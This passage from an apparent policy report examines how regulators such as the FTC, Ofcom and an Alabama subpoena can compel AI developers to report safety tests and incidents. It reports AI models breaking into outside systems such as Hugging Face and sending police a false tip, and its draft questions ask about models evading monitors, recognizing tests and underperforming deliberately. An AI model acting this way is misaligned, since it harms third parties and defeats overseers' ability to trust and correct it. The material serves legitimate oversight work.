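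Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can send an information notice under the Online Safety Act 2023 to a service the Act covers or to someone else who holds relevant information. Its powers suit software well because they let it make a company perform a test, or show Ofcom's staff remotely and in real time how an algorithm works. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer, interview staff, and appoint an outside expert to write a report. An agency designing a new AI law could copy most of these powers.

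As originally passed, the Act covers only search engines, pornography sites and services where users can encounter each other's content. A chatbot that searches the web may fall under it, while one that only talks privately to a single user may not. Ofcom ran into this limit in early 2026, after people used xAI's Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people. It could investigate X, the social network where many of the images appeared, but said the Act did not let it investigate images made with the separate Grok service.

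Australia's eSafety Commissioner can send a company a notice asking how it meets the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, which have mentioned generative AI explicitly since 2024. The company must answer, though falling short of the expectations doesn't in itself break the law. Like a Section 6(b) order, a notice therefore requires answers about practices that may be legal.

In October 2025 the Commissioner sent notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, four AI companion services whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. The Commissioner asked how they protected children from sexual conversations and from encouragement to harm themselves. Small companies like these rarely appear in debates about frontier AI, and they may use models that someone else built. A notice to such a company can show how a model behaves with real users, which its original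 developer may not know.

The Commissioner can also send a periodic notice, which requires a company to report at set intervals. In 2024 the office used such notices to make eight technology companies report on child abuse material every six months for two years. American officials could use the same method to study AI developers. The FTC already has the power, since Section 6(b) covers annual reports as well as special ones.

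### Combining reporting duties with one-off demands

The European and Californian responses to the Hugging Face break-in show why a regulator needs both a standing reporting duty and the power to make one-off demands. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which could demand better documents if its staff judged the company's insufficient. In California, the incident fell below the reporting threshold, so the emergency services office had no report to follow up, and it had no express power to order one.

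A standing duty to report also settles practical matters that companies would otherwise decide for themselves. Fischer and Presta recount that when OpenAI finally told the country about the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics website, it wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. A good reporting law names the office to contact, sets the deadline, and makes clear whether the developer or the outside lab has to report.

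One-off demands can reveal which incidents the law's definition leaves out. Suppose a developer files two incident reports in a year. A regulator could order it to list every occasion on which an agent acted outside its permitted environment, whether or not anyone was hurt. If the list has 60 entries, including the two already reported, the legal definition covers one in 30. The regulator can read the other 58 and decide which kinds of event developers should have a standing duty to report. GovAI already recommends extending reporting to near misses and to models in training, evaluation or internal use, and a list like this would show how many extra reports to expect.

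AI agents produce enormous logs, and a company may delete them long before anyone orders it to produce them. It could then truthfully answer many questions by saying that it no longer had the records. GovAI therefore recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep.

Neither tool makes a developer notice its own failures sooner, as the Medicare breach showed. In another case of late detection, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July 2026. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so even with a 24-hour reporting deadline, the police would have learned of it only a few days sooner.

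If follow-up demands become routine, companies may be as guarded in their incident reports as they are under investigation because, as Hoefer observes, a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use a frank report. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for early, candid reports. In November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news item and a fairly weak source. Any such protection should cover only what the company reported on time, so it shouldn't extend to a serious failure that the company knew about and left out, and that a later demand uncovered.

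## Writing the questions about safety testing and known failures

The company's lawyers will answer the questions as written, whichever legal power an official uses, so a loosely worded question can miss facts that the company has on file. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) is a useful example. The FTC sent it to seven companies whose chatbots can act as friends or advisers, and much of it deals with safety testing.

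### The companion chatbot study

The FTC voted 3–0 in September 2025 to send the order to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It said it wanted to know how these companies test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' engagement, and what they tell parents about the risks.

Two commissioners were particularly interested in what the companies already knew. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) cited reports that employees might have warned their companies about releasing chatbots without doing enough to protect young users. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) mentioned news articles suggesting that companies had known about some risks and not disclosed them. Meador added that law enforcement inquiries could follow if the facts warranted them.

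As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report on the study. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he expected to release the report "sometime next year" and that the FTC usually takes about five years to complete a 6(b) study. That estimate seems too high, since the five finished studies in the earlier table each took less than four years. He also said the FTC had picked the companies "very selectively" so that the study wouldn't drag on. Even so, a report in 2027 would come out 16 to 27 months after the orders.

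### The terms of the answer

Each company had 45 days from receiving the order to file its special report. An official who had prepared the report or supervised its preparation had to swear to it. If the company couldn't answer a question fully, it had to give the information it had and explain why the answer was incomplete. Anyone drafting a demand should copy that instruction, because it stops a company from leaving a gap without disclosing it. The FTC also asked for every document the company had relied on in preparing its answers, so staff could check a summary against the records.

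Within 14 days, the company had to tell staff which questions it couldn't answer fully because someone else held the information, and who that was. This requirement is especially useful in AI, where a contractor may have run the red-team tests or another company may have trained the model. Staff can send that party a second demand while they wait for the first answers. The covering letter from the FTC's secretary, Tabor (2025), also asked each company to discuss by September 25 the timing and format of its submission, and promised ten days' notice before the FTC disclosed anything marked confidential.

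Most questions covered the period from January 1, 2022, almost 11 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to the date the company fully complied. The FTC set no starting date for questions about the companies' rules, age limits and research. In June 2026, about eight months after the 45-day deadline, Ferguson told MLex that the companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving, so some of them were probably still answering.

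### Testing and release decisions

In specification 11, the FTC asked how each company had trained, tested and red-teamed its product before release, and the underlying model too if the company had developed it. It also asked which safeguards the company had considered or tested, whether it had adopted each one and, if not, why not. The question about rejected safeguards may be the best in the order, because any company can look careful by listing the safeguards it uses, but a rejected safeguard shows that someone saw a risk. The company may have rejected it because it didn't work, or because it would have reduced the time people spent chatting.

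Specification 12 required the company to describe its release standards and any assessment of possible harm for the first version of a product and for each later version with materially different features. For each assessment, the company had to state the version and release date, the harms identified, the metrics and thresholds used, and the job title of the person responsible for approving release.

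That list includes the threshold for passing a test but not the test's result. The company also had to describe its assessments "in detail", which arguably covers results. But a cautious lawyer could report that sexual replies to minors had to stay below 1% of conversations and leave out the measured rate. The FTC expressly asked for results in specification 14, on safeguards tested after release, so it probably left them out of specification 12 by mistake.

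The FTC also asked about rejected safeguards but did not expressly ask about rejected tests. A company that considered testing for a particular harm and decided against it might have nothing to report. This wording allows the deliberate ignorance that Commissioner Bedoya had criticized in the social media study.

Specifications 13 and 14 cover the period after release. The FTC asked whether companies detect harm with automated classifiers, human reviewers or a complaint system, and which safeguards they had since added, rejected or removed. Drafters can easily forget to ask about removals, but the question matters because a system card describes a model's safeguards at release and may not mention that the company later switched one off.

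### Recorded harms, complaints and research

Specification 15(d) comes closest to an incident log. For each chatbot output "that You have associated with" a harm, the FTC asked for the date, the user's age group, the type of harm and what the company did about it. The quoted phrase limits the answer to failures the company has already labeled. A company with no reviewers could therefore truthfully report no harmful conversations, while one with diligent reviewers could report thousands. FTC staff will have to read each total alongside the answer to specification 13, which shows how hard the company looked for harms.

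The FTC didn't ask when the company discovered each harm. Without that date, staff can't tell whether the company responded within a day or overlooked the problem for a year.

In specification 17, the FTC asked for monthly counts of complaints and how many the company had escalated. It also asked for the relevant complaints, with users' identities removed, and for all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised. This last request addresses Holyoak's worry directly, because it covers employees' concerns that never went through a formal reporting process, and the order's definition of a document includes Slack messages and work-related chats on employees' own phones.

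Specification 19 covers research into whether a product is linked to any harm or to the time people spend using it. For each study, the company had to give the title, the people responsible, the start and end dates, the number and ages of the subjects, the methods and the findings. The FTC's regular cigarette reports had never included such information about what the companies' own researchers knew. The dates could reveal that a company stopped a study early.

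### Three ways of asking for the same fact

The FTC used three phrases throughout the order, and each lets a company leave out different things. Suppose a developer's tests show that its chatbot encourages self-harm in 3% of simulated conversations with teenagers. An engineer argues in a chat thread for delaying the release. The company adds a filter and releases the chatbot on time.

If the FTC tells the company to "describe in detail" its testing, the company has to write a narrative that explains any material changes, with their dates and reasons. The company could truthfully write that it tested for self-harm, found a problem and added a filter, but the FTC might not learn about the 3% or the engineer's objection.

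The order doesn't define "documents sufficient to show". On an ordinary reading, the company chooses enough documents to establish a fact and keeps the rest. It might hand over its testing policy and the final approval form. This saves work for both sides and is adequate for establishing a launch date or a price. It works poorly for uncovering a disagreement, because the company can choose documents from the side that won.

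A request for "all documents" should produce raw results, drafts and chat threads. The FTC used this wording for only a few subjects, including staff concerns and the companies' rules. Even this wording won't obtain conversations that nobody wrote down or messages that the company deleted. The company can also withhold legally privileged documents if it lists them and explains its claim of privilege. If its lawyers commissioned the review of a failure, the most thorough analysis of what went wrong may appear only as an entry on that list.

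Alabama dealt with deleted records better than the FTC did. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to answer 16 requests about the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents. If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI has to say who destroyed it, when, how and why, which the FTC didn't ask of the chatbot companies.

### What the definitions leave out

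If the FTC sent the chatbot order to OpenAI again today, OpenAI could probably omit the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in from its answer.

Most of the testing questions apply only to an "AI Companion Product or Service". The FTC's order defines this as a generative AI program that people can reach through a website, application or device and that can simulate human-like communication with a user. ChatGPT fits easily, since the definition mentions educational and professional advice as well as emotional support. The order includes products still in development, so an unreleased model isn't automatically excluded. But a research model undergoing hacking tests isn't a product for anyone to chat with, and if OpenAI left that model off the list of products, the company wouldn't have to answer the later questions about it.

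The definition of an output leads to the same result. An output is something the product communicates to a user in reply, or to keep the conversation going, so it doesn't include commands that an agent sends to a stranger's server. A user must be a human in the United States, or someone the company presumes to be there, which excludes Hugging Face's servers and a teenager in Australia. The user must also have visited the product through a mobile application or a browser. Read literally, this leaves out people who use a chatbot only through a smart speaker, which looks like another slip, since the FTC counted programs on devices as products.

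"Negative Impact" is much broader. It means any actual or potential adverse effect related to the product, and the victim doesn't have to be a user. If a chatbot encouraged someone to attack a neighbor, the neighbor's injury would count. The harm still has to come from a companion product, so a break-in by a research model would not count.

The FTC designed these definitions for a study of chatbots and children, and most of them suit that purpose. An official who reused them for frontier AI would need to change more than the terminology. The questions should start from models and what they do, wherever they run, rather than from products, because an internal model may have no users.

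The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena covers unauthorized access by "any OpenAI model or agent". It also defines the July 2026 break-in using OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts as they stood on particular dates in August, so OpenAI can't narrow the request by editing its blog post.

### Why studies usually have fewer than ten recipients

The Paperwork Reduction Act limits how many companies the FTC can question quickly. The eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995) sets out the rules under the Act, which apply when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more "persons" within 12 months. The agency must publish its plan and take comments for 60 days. It then sends the questions to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which has up to 60 more days to decide. If the agency skips this process, a company that refuses to answer has a complete defense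 against any penalty.

Clearance for the generic drug study took about half a year. The FTC asked for comments by December 18, 2000 (FTC, 2000), applied to OMB in early 2001 (FTC, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, 2001), and sent the orders in April.

The White House can also stop a large study. In January 2025, days before President Trump took office, the FTC proposed a study of companies that rent out single-family homes. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed to begin the process only because the new administration would decide whether to launch the study. The rules let independent regulatory agencies, including the FTC, override OMB's disapproval, but the commissioners would have to be willing to defy the White House.

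Staying below ten recipients avoids all this. *AI companion bots* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, puts the usual number at five to ten companies. According to a post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, studies "almost always" have nine or fewer subjects because of the Act. The Act exempts investigations of particular companies, which is another reason a CID is easier to send.

A separately incorporated subsidiary counts as another person toward the limit of nine if the recipient is likely to pass the questions on to it. This probably explains the chatbot order's odd instruction that companies not seek information from such subsidiaries and supply only what they already had or could reach. It may also explain why Instagram received its own order alongside Meta, its owner.

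The FTC made the opposite choice with cigarettes. According to its *Cigarette and Smokeless Tobacco Data Collection*, the agency began sending orders to the manufacturers' ultimate parent companies so that no affiliate's data would go unreported. This put the study over the clearance threshold, and the FTC has sought clearance for it ever since. Staff who want to avoid clearance should address an AI order to the company that runs the tests. The chatbot order, for example, went to Alphabet, but its subsidiary Google makes the Gemini models.

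Under another rule, a study of frontier AI could need clearance even if it had only six or seven recipients. When an agency addresses its questions to "all or a substantial majority of an industry", the rules presume that ten or more persons are involved. That presumption could apply to an order sent to every frontier developer in the United States, even though there may be fewer than ten. The FTC could argue that counting the recipients rebuts the presumption, but a developer that wanted to delay its answer would have a credible objection.

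Clearance has some advantages. When the FTC renewed its tobacco study in 2020, public health groups suggested changes to the questions, and the FTC accepted several, including a question about nicotine pouches and a clarification that television shows included streamed ones. Outside readers of the chatbot order might well have noticed the missing test scores and the problem with smart speakers.

A sensible plan would be to send a short order to a few developers immediately and apply for clearance to send a larger, regular one. The larger order could be short too, because the rules exempt from clearance any follow-up questions that staff write to clarify a particular company's answers to approved questions.

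### Eight sample specifications

The specifications below are for a frontier developer. In them, a "model" is any AI model the company has trained, including internal and experimental versions. A "safety test" is any attempt to measure a model's dangerous abilities, its harmful behavior or the strength of its safeguards.

An "incident" is any occasion, during training, testing or use, when a model acted or tried to act outside the limits its operators had set, or evaded a safeguard or monitor. It counts wherever it happened, whether or not it hurt anyone, and even if the company later decided it was unimportant. The question covers incidents from January 1, 2025, to the date of the answer.

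1. List every database, issue tracker, chat channel and other place where the company records safety tests, incidents or staff concerns. For each, name the team responsible and state how long the company keeps the records.
2. List every model that the company has tested for dangerous abilities or allowed to act as an agent. Give its internal name, the dates when training began and ended, the dates of its first internal use and any release, and the outside systems it could reach.
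3. For each model, list every safety test that the company planned, started, finished or dropped. Give the date, the version tested, the safeguards in place, the result, and any pass mark with the date the company set it. List repeated attempts separately. If the company dropped or changed a test, explain why and name the person who decided.
4. For each decision to release a model or widen its use inside the company, name the people who made the decision and produce the documents they considered. Produce every written recommendation to delay, restrict or stop, and explain why they did not follow it.
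5. List every incident. Give the dates when it began, when the company's systems first recorded it, when an employee first recognized it, and when senior management learned of it. State how the company found it, whom it affected, whom the company told and when, and what the company changed.
6. Produce every written warning from an employee or contractor that a model, test or safeguard was unsafe, with any replies. Include chat messages. The company may replace names with codes.
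7. For each test listed under specification 3, describe any evidence that the model recognized the test, underperformed deliberately or otherwise made the result unreliable. For each month, state what share of agent activity the company monitored and what share of the alerts a person read.
8. If the company learns within a year that any answer was wrong or incomplete, file a correction within 14 days.

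The first specification addresses a problem from the social media study, in which staff struggled to tell missing records from withheld ones. In the third, the date the company set its pass mark would show whether it lowered its standard after seeing the result.

The gaps between the four dates in specification 5 point to different problems. A long gap between the first record of an incident and the first time an employee recognized it suggests that nobody was reading the logs. If employees recognized it quickly but management learned of it much later, as may have happened with the warning signs at OpenAI in late May 2026, the company has a problem with internal reporting.

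Specification 6 lets the company use codes instead of employees' names because naming people could discourage them from raising concerns. The Alabama Attorney General told OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. Investigators need names to find witnesses. In a study, the content of the warning and the company's response matter more, and staff can ask for a name later.

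The eighth specification would have helped with the Medicare breach in Australia, because OpenAI would have had to correct any earlier answer within 14 days of discovering the breach in August. The Alabama subpoena includes a similar duty to send new information. A developer might argue that Section 6(b) doesn't allow the FTC to impose this duty. The FTC could then order a second report six months later instead.

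### The burden objection and how to narrow the request

Companies nearly always object that a demand takes too much work to answer, and they are sometimes right. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, told the FTC that several full-time employees spent weeks answering its tobacco orders, far more than the 180 hours the agency had estimated. The FTC replied that 180 hours was an average for companies of very different sizes, but it raised its estimate for the largest companies to 400 hours per order. Those orders asked mainly about sales and advertising spending, which the companies already tracked.

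The chatbot order's requests for figures could take less work to answer than a request for every staff concern, even though the order looks far more demanding. In specification 8 alone, the FTC asked for 21 monthly figures about each product's users, for all users together and for each of at least four age groups. That comes to at least 4,725 figures for a product that was available throughout the 45 months to September 2025. A company with a decent database could produce most of them with a few queries, whereas finding every staff concern could mean searching years of chat messages.

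Answering a demand takes safety engineers away from testing models, because they are the people who understand the answers. For a frontier developer, this is a stronger objection than the expense. The FTC assumed a labor cost of $100 an hour for the tobacco orders, so 400 hours would cost $40,000. An AI order that took 50 times as long would cost $2 million, which a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can afford. An excessive demand also hurts the regulator. Alabama asked for all documents relating to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and the agents' logs alone could be more than its lawyers can read.

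In the chatbot order, the FTC encouraged companies to suggest ways to narrow its requests. For an AI order, agency staff could start with the model inventory and the incident list, due in 30 days, and then choose which documents they want. The search for employees' warnings could begin with the safety teams' chat channels and about 20 named people, and expand if those messages point to others. OpenAI and Anthropic could refer to answers they have already given in the FTC's investigation, as the chatbot order allowed.

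Sampling would help with minor incidents. If a developer has recorded 3,000 near misses, staff could ask for a one-line entry for each and full details of 100. The FTC should choose the 100 at random, because a company would be tempted to pick the least revealing ones. A sample can still miss rare events. If none of the 100 turned out to be serious, staff could conclude only, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 90 of the 3,000 were. The company should therefore give full details of every incident that reached an outsider's system.

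Staff should refuse to limit the order to released models or to incidents that caused harm, even though either limit would sound reasonable in a negotiation. The first would exclude the Hugging Face break-in, and the second could exclude the German wiki incident. Staff should also put every agreed change in writing so that a company can't later claim the FTC allowed it to leave something out.

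## Deadlines, penalties and court challenges

Even after the FTC and a company agree to change what an order requires, the company may answer late. If it stalls, the FTC has to take several formal steps before any penalty begins, and the penalty is too small to matter much to a large AI developer. The FTC's main leverage is a court order, which judges have usually granted, though companies have sometimes delayed the outcome for years.

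### From service to a court order

The table follows an imaginary Section 6(b) order with a 45-day deadline, the same as in the chatbot study. In this example, the company objects to every question, the commissioners take the full 40 days that the FTC's rules give them to decide, and staff act the day after the company defaults.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The FTC serves the order |
| 14 | The company's lawyers must have met FTC staff by now |
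| 20 | Last day for a petition to quash, which stops the clock on the questions it challenges |
| 60 | Commissioners reject the petition and set a new deadline 15 days away |
| 75 | The company misses the new deadline |
| 76 | The FTC serves a notice of default |
| 106 | The 30-day grace period ends |
| 107 | Daily penalties begin |

Even on this fast schedule, the company owes nothing for the first three and a half months. Most disputes would take longer, because staff would rather negotiate than declare a default.

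Under the FTC's rules, the commissioners won't consider a petition from a company that skipped the meeting, or an objection that a company didn't raise there. Senior staff can narrow the questions or extend the deadline without a vote of the commissioners. They usually also agree to rolling production, in which the company delivers its material in batches. Staff should choose the order of the batches, because otherwise a developer could spend two months sending safety policies it has already published and leave the incident list until last.

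A CID sent to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, shows how long the cooperative stage can last. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC served the demand on May 20, 2025. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and attended at least 10 working sessions, but FTC staff kept asking for more. NewsGuard petitioned to quash the demand in January 2026, almost eight months after receiving it, so staff had presumably extended the 20-day limit several times. The FTC rejected the petition in March and dropped the whole demand in April, 11 months after serving it, without ever asking a court to enforce it.

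A petition is unlikely to succeed, because the commissioners who authorized a demand also decide whether it was proper. NewsGuard argued that the FTC was retaliating against it for its journalism, relying partly on public criticism by the FTC's chair. The chair wrote the decision rejecting that argument (Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*). The FTC also normally publishes petitions, so a developer that wanted to keep an investigation quiet might prefer to go on negotiating.

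If the company still doesn't answer a Section 6(b) order, the FTC can sue for the daily penalties, ask a judge to order compliance, or both. CIDs carry no such daily penalty, so the FTC can only ask a judge to order compliance. Once a judge has done so, further refusal is contempt of court, and the judge can set a fine large enough to make the company comply.

### What a year of refusal costs

The penalty for not filing a Section 6(b) report is $698 a day (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The FTC raised it from $680 in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It would normally have risen again in 2026, but the White House budget office canceled that year's increases (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

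Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion refuses to answer for a full year after the grace period ends. It would owe 365 × $698, or $254,770. That is about 0.0025% of its yearly revenue, or 13 minutes' worth.

Answering could easily cost more than refusing. The FTC assumed a labor cost of $100 an hour for its tobacco orders, and at that rate a day's penalty would cover less than seven hours of work. If a complex AI order cost $2 million to answer, that would equal nearly eight years of penalties.

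Congress intended the penalty to be heavier than it is now. It set the amount at $100 a day in 1914, when that was worth more than $3,000 in today's money. The FTC's *Brief Overview of the Federal Trade Commission's Investigative and Law Enforcement Authority* (1995) still lists the figure as $100, and the inflation adjustments that began soon afterwards never made up for the previous 80 years of inflation. By comparison, a company that violates a final FTC order can owe $53,088 per violation. If it keeps disobeying, each day counts as a separate violation, so a year would cost up to $19.4 million. Congress could apply that rate to unanswered information orders with a one-line amendment.

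Companies answer these orders because they want to avoid a contempt fine and because an open refusal would look terrible. Anthropic told investors about the FTC's demand in its share prospectus, and defying a demand would have been harder to explain. But a company can avoid both the fine and the bad publicity by answering slowly and incompletely, as pharmacy benefit managers and social media companies did. Agency staff therefore need to decide in advance how long they will tolerate missing answers. For an AI order, two weeks after a missed deadline is a reasonable time to send a notice of default, because a model can be replaced within a few months.

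### Claire Furnace and when a company can sue

A company that thinks an order is unlawful often wants to sue immediately and answer nothing in the meantime, but the Supreme Court made that difficult in *Federal Trade Commission v. Claire Furnace Co.* (1927).

After the First World War, the FTC told coal, coke, iron and steel companies to file monthly reports on their costs, prices and output. Twenty-two of them sued in Washington in 1920. They argued that Congress could regulate trade between states but not mining and manufacturing, which happened within a single state. The lower courts agreed and blocked the orders. The Supreme Court reversed because the companies had sued too early, and it did not decide whether the questions were lawful. At that time, only the Attorney General could bring a case to enforce the orders. Nobody could make the companies answer until he did, and they could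 raise all their objections in that case.

The FTC won, but its monthly reports were supposed to track the economy as it changed, and by 1927 the questions were seven years old. A lawsuit could similarly let a modern AI developer delay its answers until they were less useful, even if the developer eventually lost.

The *Claire Furnace* rule still applies to most demands. It is easiest to justify for a CID, because the recipient risks no penalty by waiting for the FTC to sue. Under Section 6(b), by contrast, daily penalties can build up while the company waits. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld penalties against a paper company that had held back part of its answer, but indicated that the company could have gone to court for protection once it received the notice of default. A company can therefore use the grace period to sue. Few AI developers would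 need protection from a penalty of $698 a day, but *St. Regis* gives them a way into court on a predictable date.

### The Morton Salt test

When a court does consider an objection, it usually applies the test from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, and an appeals court had upheld the order. In 1947 the FTC told them to file detailed reports showing how they were obeying the order. Morton Salt and another producer refused, complaining that the agency was on a fishing expedition.

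Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the Court that an agency, like a grand jury, can investigate because it suspects a violation, or "even just because it wants assurance" that there isn't one. A demand is enforceable if the agency has legal authority for the inquiry, the demand isn't too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

This test strongly favors the regulator. Suppose the FTC orders a developer to list every occasion in the past two years when an agent acted outside its permitted environment. Section 6 covers a company's conduct and practices, so the FTC has authority. The order specifies an event and a period, so it isn't indefinite. To decide whether it is relevant, judges compare the questions with the purpose the commissioners stated when they approved the inquiry. If the commissioners had approved a study of "consumer chatbots", the developer could fairly object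 that an internal research model was irrelevant. The commissioners can prevent that objection by naming unreleased models and internal testing in the resolution approving the inquiry.

Jackson accepted, however, that an inquiry could be so sweeping and so unrelated to its proper subject that it exceeded the agency's power. A demand for every email that any OpenAI employee had sent since 2020 would probably fail. The Court also expected a company to ask the agency for reasonable terms before challenging the burden in court, so a developer that had refused to negotiate would have a weaker case.

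### The Line of Business program

The FTC's largest modern fight over Section 6(b) began with a gap in company accounts. By the early 1970s, many big American manufacturers made dozens of unrelated products but published one profit figure for the whole company, so readers could not tell whether a company earned its money from soap or from coffee. This made it hard for economists to find industries where high profits might be a sign of weak competition.

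In 1974 the FTC ordered 345 large manufacturers to divide their results for the previous year among some 260 product categories. For each category, a company had to report figures such as sales, costs, advertising, research spending, assets and profits. Later surveys went to about 450 companies. Under a related program, Corporate Patterns, the FTC asked some 1,100 companies about their output in more detailed product classes.

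Well over a hundred companies fought the orders. They said their accounts didn't follow the FTC's categories, so they would have to build new records at great expense. They also said the results would be misleading. A company with two product lines has to divide the cost of its headquarters between them, and two accountants might reasonably do it differently. Many feared that competitors would eventually see the figures.

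The complaint about shared costs had economic merit, but it did not make the orders unlawful. A federal judge in Delaware temporarily blocked the first survey for some of the companies, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1976. The other cases ended up in Washington, where the trial judge ordered the companies to comply. The federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the order in July 1978. It applied the *Morton Salt* test and held that the companies' doubts about the value of the statistics did not justify withholding the data. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that autumn.

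The FTC won four years after sending the first orders. It published its report on 1973 in 1979 and its report on 1977, the last year it covered, in 1985. Economists made good use of the figures because no comparable source existed, but the figures were years out of date when they were published.

The companies did better in Congress. According to Counsel Stack's *Additional powers of Commission*, an Act that took effect on May 28, 1980 put limits on the program that are still in the U.S. Code. The FTC may not give the public or another federal agency line-of-business data in a form that identifies the company. Only designated staff who have taken an oath may look at individual reports. The FTC may use the information only for statistics, so it can't use a company's report as evidence against that company.

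These limits apply only to the line-of-business program, so they would not cover an AI study. But AI developers have plenty of influence in Washington and could ask for similar limits, which would do much more damage in their industry. With 450 manufacturers, the FTC could publish an average without exposing any one company. If six frontier developers reported 300 incidents between them, a total would hide whether one of them was responsible for 250, and each company could subtract its own number to learn its rivals' combined total. A ban on using the answers as evidence might make the developers a little franker, but it would also stop the FTC from acting on the worst failures it found.

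The companies' complaint about shared costs is another warning for AI oversight. A company has a respectable reason to resist a question that makes it create new categories. Developers don't all define "incident" or "safety test" in the same way, so they could object on the same grounds to an order that made them reclassify years of records. An order for existing incident records, which the regulator would sort itself, would be easier to defend.

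### What an AI developer could argue

A frontier developer's weakest objection is that the FTC has no jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which have a stated social purpose but still exist to make a profit, and they clearly do business in interstate commerce. Section 6 isn't limited to consumer protection, and judges seldom decide the limits of an agency's powers while it is still collecting facts, so a developer would also have a weak case if it argued that catastrophic risk is a matter for the national security agencies rather than the FTC.

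A nonprofit evaluator such as METR would have a better case that it is outside the FTC's authority. Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors news organizations, argued that its nonprofit status put it outside that authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The judge ruled for Media Matters on other grounds.

Companies complain about burden much more often, but courts usually respond by narrowing the demand rather than canceling it. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit said that some burden is to be expected, and that courts would step in only if compliance threatened to seriously disrupt a company's normal business. A developer with billions in revenue can't show this through legal fees alone. It has a better argument if compliance would take its safety engineers away from their work,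 but a judge might well respond by extending the deadline or letting it answer from a sample of the logs. If the order was already short, the judge would have little to cut.

Trade secrecy affects how the FTC handles an answer but is rarely a reason to withhold one. Section 6(f) forbids the FTC to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and courts generally treat that protection as adequate. Some of an AI developer's answers would be dangerous if they leaked, a problem the manufacturers of the 1970s didn't have. A leaked report on how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could harm people who have nothing to do with the company. The developer could reasonably ask FTC staff to read such material on its premises. Staff should agree if they can take notes and return, because refusing would give the developer its most sympathetic argument in court.

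Attorney-client privilege is a strong argument for withholding a small class of documents. If, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's lawyers interviewed staff to give the company legal advice, the FTC probably can't obtain the interview notes. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege covers communications and not the facts in them, so OpenAI would still have to say when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and which employees knew.

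Companies sometimes hire technical investigators through their lawyers so that the report will be privileged too, but this doesn't always work. After Capital One suffered a large data breach in 2019, a federal court in Virginia ordered it to hand over a security firm's report, because the bank would have needed a similar report even if nobody had sued. The same reasoning could apply to a developer's report on a rogue agent, since the developer has to investigate for engineering purposes. The FTC can improve its chances by asking for the logs and test results behind a report as well as the report itself.

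Compelled speech is the least settled argument. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court that covers California considered a state law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children, and to give those reports to the state's attorney general on request. The court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies offer opinions on a disputed subject. Most frontier developers are based in California, so they could cite the ruling in courts there.

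A compelled-speech objection is much weaker against a demand for facts or existing documents than against a demand for opinions. If the FTC ordered a developer to "assess the risk that your models will cause a catastrophe", the company could say that the government was making it express an opinion it didn't hold. That argument is much less convincing if the FTC asks for the date of an incident or a risk assessment the company has already written. Courts have enforced demands for business facts for more than a century, and a ruling that such demands are unconstitutional would cripple tax and securities law as well as the FTC. An agency can avoid most of the legal risk by asking what the company did, measured and recorded.

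### Retaliation and the Media Matters case

Courts have been more receptive to recipients who say the government is punishing them for their opinions. In November 2023, Media Matters reported that companies' advertisements on X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. X, which Elon Musk owns, sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded its records. Federal courts blocked the attorneys general's demands as probable retaliation.

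The FTC followed with its own CID in May 2025. It asked for 20 categories of information, including Media Matters' budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources, and its communications with groups that track hate speech. The law requires a CID to describe the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may have violated, but this one did neither. Media Matters sued in June, and in August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily blocked the demand.

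The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend her decision during its appeal. On October 23 the court refused by two votes to one in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The majority accepted that, under *Claire Furnace*, a recipient must normally wait for the FTC to enforce a CID before challenging it. But Media Matters had shown that it was already being harmed, because other groups had stopped working with it and its editors had dropped a story about the FTC. If the FTC never went to court, that harm could continue indefinitely without any judge considering it.

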